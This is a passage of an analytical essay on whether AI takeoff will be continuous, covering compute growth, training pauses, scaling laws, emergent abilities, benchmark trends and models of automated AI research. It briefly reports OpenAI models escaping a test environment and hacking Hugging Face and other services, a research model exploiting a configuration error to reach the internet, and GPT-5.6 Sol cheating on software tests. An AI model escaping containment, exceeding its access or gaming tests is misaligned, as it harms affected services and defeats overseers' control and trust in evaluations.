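A smaller jump is possible because no developer puts most of the world's compute, or even most of its own, into a single training run. OpenAI used around 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, companies running openly released models, and other uses such as Instagram's recommendation systems. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and experiments also take a large share.

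The same assumption about the speed of an H100 gives an upper limit on what concentrating compute on one training run could achieve. If OpenAI had stopped everything else at the end of 2025 and trained one model on its whole fleet for three months, the run would have used about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 11 times as much as Grok 4. The fivefold trend, counted from Grok 4's release in July 2025, reaches that level around the start of 2027, so OpenAI would have been about nine months ahead of it. A run using every operational AI chip in the world for the same three months would have been about 100 times as large as Grok 4's and about two years ahead of the trend.

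OpenAI is unlikely to put all its compute into one training run, because it has around a billion users to serve. Chips scattered across many sites are also unlikely to be combined for one run, because they have to exchange results constantly and can't easily do so over long distances. But compute can change hands much faster than anyone can build it. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of what Anthropic is estimated to have had at the end of 2025. A merger of large developers or a government takeover could transfer more than that at once. Rentals, mergers and takeovers are probably the most plausible ways for one actor's compute to jump, though the world's total supply still limits the size of the jump.

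### Pauses and funding gaps

Gleave allowed one exception, a revival after an "AI winter", or slump in funding. A pause in training could have a similar effect. The compute that idle chips could have supplied during the pause is lost, but if the stock of chips keeps growing, the first run after the pause can be larger than the last run before it.

How much larger a training run can be after a pause depends on whether people keep buying chips. If they do, and supply keeps growing fivefold a year, a one-year pause allows a run five times larger. If spending stays flat, or disappears and then returns to its old level, the gain comes only from better chips. For that case, the table uses the recent improvement rate of 49% a year. This is probably too high for a slump, because AI sales pay for much of the work on AI chips.

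| Length of pause or gap | Increase if supply stays on trend | Increase from better chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 5% | 1% |
| Two weeks | 6% | 2% |
| Three months | 1.5× | 1.1× |
| One year | 5× | 1.5× |
| Five years | 3,125× | 7.3× |

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 belong in the top rows. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer, and that run was still on hold on 26 August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI said that meeting its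 new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. That pause has ended too. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is hard to reconcile with a pause that began around 20 September.

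Eleven days of growth at the usual rate adds about 5% to the available compute, which is too little to make a noticeable difference to a finished model. Other developers could also keep training while OpenAI was stopped. The pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes halt its most advanced training for reasons unrelated to the supply of chips. If all the leading developers halted training for much longer but kept building data centres, they would create a significant overhang.

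Even then, unless supply speeds up during a pause, the jump in compute afterward cannot exceed the growth that the trend would have produced in that time. After a year without training, a run five times larger than the last one would only return compute to the old trend. That would not be a discontinuity, but it would still be a large step from the last system anyone had studied, which matters to anyone hoping to learn from gradual warnings. A pause would have to last nearly three years to produce a step as large as the old hundredfold gap between GPT models.

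A funding gap looks less dangerous by this measure. If funding stopped for five years and then returned to its old level, developers could train a model with about seven times the compute of the last one. The earlier trend would have multiplied compute by more than 3,000 over those years. Better chips alone would take about 23 years to allow a 10,000-fold increase. Gleave's winter could produce a burst of rapid progress, but compute would exceed the old trend only if investors returned with vastly more money than before. Researchers might also find better methods during the gap and run them on whatever compute was available, but that jump would come more from new ideas than from a larger supply of compute.

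### If spending stops growing

Growth in the supply of compute seems more likely to fall below its trend than to jump above it. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in that year. A developer can outgrow the industry only while it can still take share from others. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world total. They double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five.

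After that, their growth depends on how fast the whole industry can expand. To keep that growth at fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even allowing for better chips. If spending merely doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI itself starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Money is already getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. However, *Trends in AI* says that the growth in compute, power and spending appears set to continue through 2030. The two views are compatible if the leading developers spend the next few years taking compute from everybody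 else.

Progress would slow if spending levelled off, but it would not stop. Data centres would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep improving. If training compute eventually grew only as fast as performance per dollar, at 1.49× a year, the formula from Ho and colleagues implies that it would contribute about 0.07 units of capability a year instead of 0.24. If better methods still added 0.30, total progress would slow by about a third. Methods would probably improve more slowly too, since developers need compute for experiments and some methods help only in large runs. If the contribution from methods fell in the same proportion as the contribution from compute, total progress would slow by about 70%.

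A slowdown like this would delay very capable AI without making its arrival sudden. It would, however, weaken the case for treating compute as the main driver. If methods kept improving at the same pace, compute's share of progress in this example would drop from 44% to about 18%. An idea worth one year of progress today would then be worth about a year and a half, because overall progress would be slower.

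## Whether capability rises smoothly as compute grows

Steady growth in compute leads to a continuous takeoff only if capability does not jump. A language model's average error in predicting text falls very smoothly as compute grows. But a small fall in error can take a system from almost never finishing a task to usually finishing it, so capability may jump even while error falls smoothly.

### What ten times the compute does

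If developers always divide their compute between parameters and training text in the best proportion, the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues reduces to a single variable:

L = E + K × C^(−γ)

L is again the loss, E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and C is the training compute. K is a constant that sets the size of the removable error, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly that error shrinks as compute grows. γ equals αβ/(α + β), where α and β are the earlier exponents for parameters and text. This relation is called a power law because the removable error varies with a fixed power of compute.

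Ten times the compute multiplies the removable error by 10^(−γ). Gundlach and colleagues measured γ = 0.093 for transformers, which means a 19% cut in removable error. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) give a γ of about 0.15 and a cut of about 30%. Halving the removable error takes about 1,700 times the compute with the first exponent and about 90 times with the second.

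Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 cannot be removed. With the smaller exponent, ten times the compute removes 19% of the removable loss, bringing the total down to 1.94. Each further tenfold increase removes 19% of the removable loss that remains, so the curve has no sudden drops.

Researchers found this regularity in data rather than deriving it from a theory, so it could fail at some larger scale. Outsiders have had little way to check, because developers rarely publish the loss of their best models. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has now released the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so each can be calculated from the other.

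### From fewer mistakes to finished tasks

Suppose a task has 50 steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. The system then completes the task with probability p^50. The last column of the table gives the task length that the same system would complete half the time.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps completed half the time |
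|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 693 |

Accuracy per step rises by only nine percentage points between the first row and the third, but completion rises from one attempt in 200 to three in five. Somebody who counted only finished tasks would see little improvement as the error rate halved from 10% to 5%, and much more as it fell further. The rise is steep but continuous, and a system with 97% accuracy per step would complete the task 22% of the time.

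In real tasks, a system that checks its work can recover from a mistake, and some steps are much harder than others, so forecasts of task performance are less reliable than forecasts of loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews several attempts to extend scaling laws to particular tasks and describes the results as substantially noisier. One reason is that post-training can change a model's scores a lot while pretraining compute stays the same.

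### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper accepts that scale had predictably improved performance on many tasks. On others, including multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then did much better. Nobody could have predicted this improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models.

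Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Accuracy and exact match give no credit for an answer that is almost right, as in the 50-step example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their argument that the sharp jumps disappear when one plots a smooth metric for the same models, such as the probability they give to each correct piece of text. A small test can also miss an ability that is present but rarely succeeds, because a system that succeeds 0.5% of the time will fail all of 100 attempts about 60% of the time.

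Other researchers similarly scored models on the perplexity of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and found smooth improvement on almost every task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that this is the wrong measure, because a model can assign a higher probability to both the right and wrong options without getting better at telling them apart.

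They make a similar complaint about the Brier score, a smooth metric on which lower is better. In their example, two models ignore the question, yet one scores 1.5 and the other 0.75. On a four-option test with the right answers evenly spread, a model would average 1.5 if it always put all its confidence in option A, and 0.75 if it gave each option a quarter. The score halves, though neither model knows anything about the subject. So while a harsh metric can hide real progress, a smooth one can also show steady progress where there is no ability.

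Du and colleagues found that some abilities appeared only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and that the threshold remained when they used continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, also rejects the claim that the jumps disappear under such metrics. It lists modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around like hours on a clock), questions about the periodic table and two translation tasks as cases that stay discontinuous. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a different criticism, that the supposedly new abilities come from a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and the examples in the prompt.

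The reply from Schaeffer and colleagues probably explains many of the jumps, but real-world effects can still be sudden because some outcomes are all-or-nothing. An AI that gets 49 of the 50 steps of a cyberattack right may not have broken in, and its victim will notice only the first complete success. A smooth metric lets people anticipate that success. But if Du and colleagues are right, some abilities can't be anticipated this way, because performance stays at chance until the loss reaches a value that nobody knew in advance.

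### Abrupt changes within a training run

Some sudden changes appear in the loss as well as in test scores. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones for a long time, then learns the general rule within a short stretch of further training. Researchers first saw this in small networks learning arithmetic. Early in training, ordinary language models abruptly form a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. They quickly get much better at using earlier text, and the loss curve has a bump at that point.

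A gradual process may still underlie a sudden improvement in performance. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had grokked and found that the general mechanism had been forming well before performance on new examples improved. But they knew what to look for only because they had already worked out how the finished network did addition. Nobody understands a frontier model in that way. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in miniature language models and compares them to thresholds that GPT-3 seemed to cross, though a resemblance between models of such different sizes is weak evidence.

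Gleave answered that somebody would already have trained systems almost as good. That answer holds if each generation of models goes through the same change. Even if the previous model changed late in its training and the new one early, both have the ability by the end of training, and the new one is only somewhat better. The early bump is a change of this kind, since small models have it too.

The answer is weaker if the change requires a scale nobody has reached before. The next-best system would then lack the ability, even if its loss were almost as low. *takes on takeoff*, a set of online notes, describes two ways this could happen. A technique that fails at every smaller scale may start to work at a larger one, or a network's internal structure may reorganise at some size with no change in technique. Rivals would probably cross the same threshold within months, because their compute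 is growing too. But the notes add that a method many laboratories were bound to find could still produce systems with very different safety properties. The slightly weaker systems Gleave describes would be useful as warnings only if they resembled the new one in the ways that matter for safety.

### The recent record

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, using the same approach as the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues. The best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in December 2024, and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 167. The index has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch AI analysis, finds that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024, which implies roughly eight points a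 year before then. Growth therefore sped up once, around the time of the first reasoning models, and has stayed close to the new rate since.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different scale, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 12 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised estimates, reports growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

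In the 50-step example, cutting a system's error rate per step to a tenth makes the tasks it completes in half of its attempts ten times longer. If real tasks worked the same way, tenfold growth in that length over a year would raise the completion rate on the 50-step task from 0.5% to 60.5%. At the older rate of growth, the same rise would take about two years.

The two measures agree fairly well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to a doubling of METR's stricter horizon, which requires 80% success. At 14 or 15 points a year, that horizon should double about every four months.

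By early 2026, METR's tests had become too easy for the best models. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports. METR could only say that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's frequent cheating. Even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy that estimate was, and Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. A real jump at the top of the range would have been just as hard to recognise.

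Equal gains on the time-horizon scale can also reflect unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Most of the increase in horizon from GPT-4 to o1 falls within that 2-to-30-minute range, so the tenfold increase there may reflect a fairly modest gain in ability.

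METR has since added harder tasks in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). These include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that calls for judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

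The results on ARC-AGI-3 look very different. This benchmark consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day, using a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. The 37-point difference shows that scores depend on the harness as well as the model.

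### Why single benchmarks leap

The model behind Epoch AI's index predicts both the steady line and the leaps. It assumes that a system's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

The number a sets how steep the curve is. When a system's capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, a large gain in capability barely changes the score. When capability is near the difficulty, a small gain changes the score a lot. When it is far above, the score stops rising because the system already gets nearly everything right.

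Converting scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, undoes this effect. On ARC-AGI-3 the three best scores become about −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The log-odds rose by about 4.5 in the four months to July and 1.4 in the next six weeks, roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three scores from different models cannot establish a trend, and a score as low as 0.5% is hard to measure accurately. Still, the scores are consistent with either fast, steady improvement or a jump.

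The way people design benchmarks also makes sudden jumps in scores more likely. A test that current systems already pass is of little use, so researchers usually choose new tests on which systems score poorly, then move on to harder ones once systems do well. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that results on successive tests cannot simply be joined into one line, because each test measures something different. For example, nobody could have predicted from speech recognition scores in 2013 that reading comprehension scores would rise sharply after 2016.

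A combined index rises gradually because its parts jump at different times. If ten abilities each arrived overnight, one every three months, their average would climb at a nearly constant rate for two and a half years.

Something similar may explain why success on varied work rises more slowly than scores on a narrow test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In log-odds these are gains of 1.0 and 1.3, compared with 5.8 on ARC-AGI-3 over a slightly shorter period. The research tasks were very mixed, and agents succeeded at 79% of those that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run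 models for users.

### What a combined index can hide

An index can hide real jumps. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks, and in a plain average of that many, a rise from 0 to 100% on one benchmark adds only 2.6 percentage points. Their method is more sophisticated than an average, but it still gives each model a single number for general capability, so an isolated leap in one skill appears mostly as a poor fit on one benchmark. The index also leaves out any ability that no benchmark measures.

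A single number also cannot show that a model has improved in some ways and worsened in others. Zvi thought GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, was more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. This is one person's impression, but an index could easily record such a model as a small, ordinary improvement.

The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark data may show only which of two models is better, not by how much. A small gain in score could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. If that is right, Epoch AI's line is straight partly because of the S-curve the analysts chose, and another reasonable choice might bend it. Forecasters could avoid some of this problem by measuring how long other developers take to match a new model. That measure uses only the order of the models, so rescaling the scores doesn't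 change it.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80% success on real internal work only for tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. By comparison, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks was about four hours. He also finds that the 80% horizon for real work is growing much more slowly than METR's trend suggests. His adjustments for unclear or impossible requests are debatable, but METR itself expected a gap between its tidy tasks and ordinary work. The steady exponential therefore describes well-specified tasks, and ability on messier work may follow a different curve, though none of this evidence points to a jump.

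The index therefore supports the third premise for broad ability on tasks that people can easily score. It is much weaker evidence about any particular ability, including some of the most worrying ones, such as skill at breaking into computer systems.

### Progress inside a laboratory and progress in public

Most of these figures describe models as of their release or testing date. Laboratories see progress earlier and in smaller steps. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that three recent unreleased models finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three were better than any public model.

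METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The internal models do not fit the view that there was one step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue for that view.

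A sudden jump in capability remains possible. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. With so few models, a jump and a steeper climb are hard to tell apart.

Either way, the departure from the old trend is small by AI Impacts' standard, which sets a threshold of ten years. Two years of progress in one puts Anthropic about a year ahead of the old trend. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Capability can therefore grow faster or slower while compute grows at its usual pace. This is compatible with the premise that capability does not jump unless compute does, but it means that compute's growth rate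 alone cannot predict how fast capability will rise.

The size of the acceleration is open to doubt. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's gain in the public record came from catching up with the frontier. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals, saying the details would help others go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

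Secrecy can make steady progress look sudden to outsiders. The recent slope in METR's graph is about 29 points a year. If a laboratory kept improving at that rate but released nothing for four months, the public would then see a gain of nearly ten points in a day, equal to about eight months of progress at the old rate. The known gaps between internal and public models are smaller so far. dprkay notes that two of the internal results share dates with public models, presumably because they are versions of the same systems, and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress. A longer delay, whether for safety or commercial advantage, would give the laboratory's own staff the gradual warnings that Shah hoped for, while governments and other researchers would get them all at once.

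## Whether automated AI research would end the dependence on compute

If AI speeds up AI research more and more, as it seems to have begun doing at Anthropic, compute could stop being the main driver of progress around the time AI becomes very capable. Premise 4 would then fail even if nobody discovered a new kind of AI.

### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson published the best-known model of this feedback in 2023, when he worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. His *Takeoff speeds report* splits effective compute into three quantities, with software efficiency measured against the algorithms of 2020:

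effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × software efficiency

The next step converts effective compute into capability. Davidson measures capability as the share of all paid cognitive tasks that an AI could readily do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. An AI can readily do a task if an employer could profitably hand it over after less than a year of adjustments. His best guess is that training an AI able to do 100% of the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20%. He interpolates for the shares in between.

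The length of takeoff is the time developers need to cross that gap. In one of Davidson's examples, spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and FLOP per dollar and software efficiency grow at 40% each. The growth rates of quantities multiplied together add up, so effective compute grows at 110% a year, and a 10,000-fold increase takes

ln(10,000) / 1.10 ≈ 8.4 years

Feedback shortens the time needed to cross the gap. Once investors see how much work AI can do, they put more money into it. AI also does more of the design of chips and algorithms, so FLOP per dollar and software efficiency rise faster. The next AI can then do a larger share of tasks, including research, and the cycle repeats. When Davidson simulated these effects, the median time to cross the gap was three years, according to Open Philanthropy. Crossing it that quickly requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold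 a year. He expects AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than one further year.

The simulation has no sudden jumps, but in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson still puts the chance that a continuous takeoff would last less than a year at about 15%, and less than five years at about 60%. His main reason for expecting a longer takeoff is that AI's abilities are uneven, so it might do the 20% of tasks that suit it long before it can do the rest.

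The size of the gap is very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten calls the considerations behind it hand-wavy, and Davidson's range runs from tenfold to a billionfold. The three-year result needs only modest feedback, because at the 11.6-fold annual growth in effective compute from the earlier worked example, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in 3.8 years with no acceleration. Feedback matters much more if spending on chips levels off.

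Davidson's result is evidence about how fast takeoff would be, but little evidence about whether it would be continuous, because his framework assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute. According to the version of the report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), AGI arrives in this framework through improving and scaling current approaches, without a new paradigm.

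### Better software on the same chips

Davidson's model lets spending and hardware grow along with software. In a software intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating without growth in either, as AI systems improved AI algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, argues that this could happen if the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

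Suppose that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year, and that each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Each interval is a quarter shorter than the last, so any number of doublings would fit into four years, though in reality some physical limit would intervene. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

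The number of AI researchers could be huge, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. In an example from Davidson that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, a developer trains AGI in four months and then uses a tenth of the same chips to run copies of it. That is enough for about 100 million copies. Davidson supposes that 20,000 human researchers now double software efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work, and that a doubling will be 100 times harder by the time AGI exists. The 100 million copies could still do that much work in about two weeks. (Davidson says about a month.)

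### The bottleneck objection

The two-week figure assumes that researchers only need to think. In practice they have to train models to find out which ideas work, and the copies would all be waiting for the same chips. Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two inputs:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The number r measures how easily one input can replace the other. If r is 1, they are interchangeable. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a), and more labour always raises Y, though by less and less. If r is negative, the scarcer input limits Y.

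To see how far labour alone could take research, keep K fixed and let L grow without limit. When r is negative, L^r is 1 divided by an ever larger number, so the second term in the brackets shrinks to nothing. That leaves

Y → [aK^r]^(1/r) = a^(1/r) × K

With a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Without more compute, a laboratory could never improve its software more than 32 times as fast as it does today, however many AI researchers it ran. The table shows the pace of improvement, as a multiple of today's, for several amounts of labour.

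| Research labour | r = −0.4 | r = −0.2 | r = −0.1 | r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000× | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000× | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI has used this formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Nobody had a good estimate of r for AI research, so Epoch's researchers looked at other industries. A study of American manufacturing implies that r is about −0.4, and they concluded that at such a value an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson's reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), puts economists' estimates between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. Research would not stay at the ceiling either, because the same number of experiments would produce less progress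 as good ideas became harder to find.

### Does the formula fit AI research?

Davidson has several reasons to think that r is closer to zero for AI research. The economists' data come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. Their estimates are also mostly short-run. Given time, people reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, and over long periods r looks close to zero. Very fast AI researchers might make those changes in days or weeks.

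The manufacturing studies also measure the number of workers but not whether they have become smarter. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if everyone in the field were as good as its best people instead of its median ones, and their median answer was six times.

I think Davidson's best argument is that K should measure experiments, because compute matters to researchers only as a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so K would not stay fixed during an explosion. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest training runs, and that efficiency doesn't increase the number of those. Davidson replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, since the largest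 runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

The scale-dependent methods that Gundlach and colleagues identified are a problem for that reply, because a small experiment could easily miss their value. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson considers it a crux whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

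Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the relationship directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using spending and staffing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They report the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r), so values below 1 mean a bottleneck. With total research compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour could easily replace compute. With the number of near-frontier experiments as the input, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

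So the same data support either side, depending on whether experiments have to be large. The data are also poor. For example, Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory kept the same ratio of research compute to training compute every year.

The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight a, which has received less attention. Davidson sets it at 0.5 and treats it as less important. If r is −0.2, the ceiling is about 410 when a is 0.3, 32 when a is 0.5, and about 6 when a is 0.7. If laboratories spend their money efficiently, a should equal compute's share of research spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the other two-thirds, the ceiling would be 7.6 at the same value of r.

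A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* distrusts the whole approach because its formula treats today's mix of inputs as balanced. Compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by perhaps three or four. Someone applying the formula in a world with very little compute could have "proved" that unlimited compute would make progress only a few times faster.

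Davidson guesses that r lies between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion largely intact. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute will at some point rise at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. That wide range seems reasonable given how little anyone knows about r. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing evidence is less reliable than most people realise. A laboratory could learn a lot by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive.

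### What AI was contributing by 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff used chatbots between 2023 and 2025 for tasks such as writing short pieces of code, then moved to agents that could write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI stands for "recursive self-improvement") reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the coding agent Claude Code, and that code output per person has risen eightfold.

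OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on agents. The median researcher's daily spending on them rose from nearly nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart from an OpenAI report that Willison (2026) reproduces. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July. This matters for premise 4 because a laboratory that replaces people with AI still depends on compute, which it now needs for labour as well as for experiments.

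Code and spending are weak measures of progress in research. In surveys, technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff put theirs at about four times, an estimate Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. One test of discovery uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants had made 82 improvements that together made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a highly optimised version, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that their contributions were small. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

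Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. In their model this happens if

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They set the first factor at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, meaning that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The second factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive.

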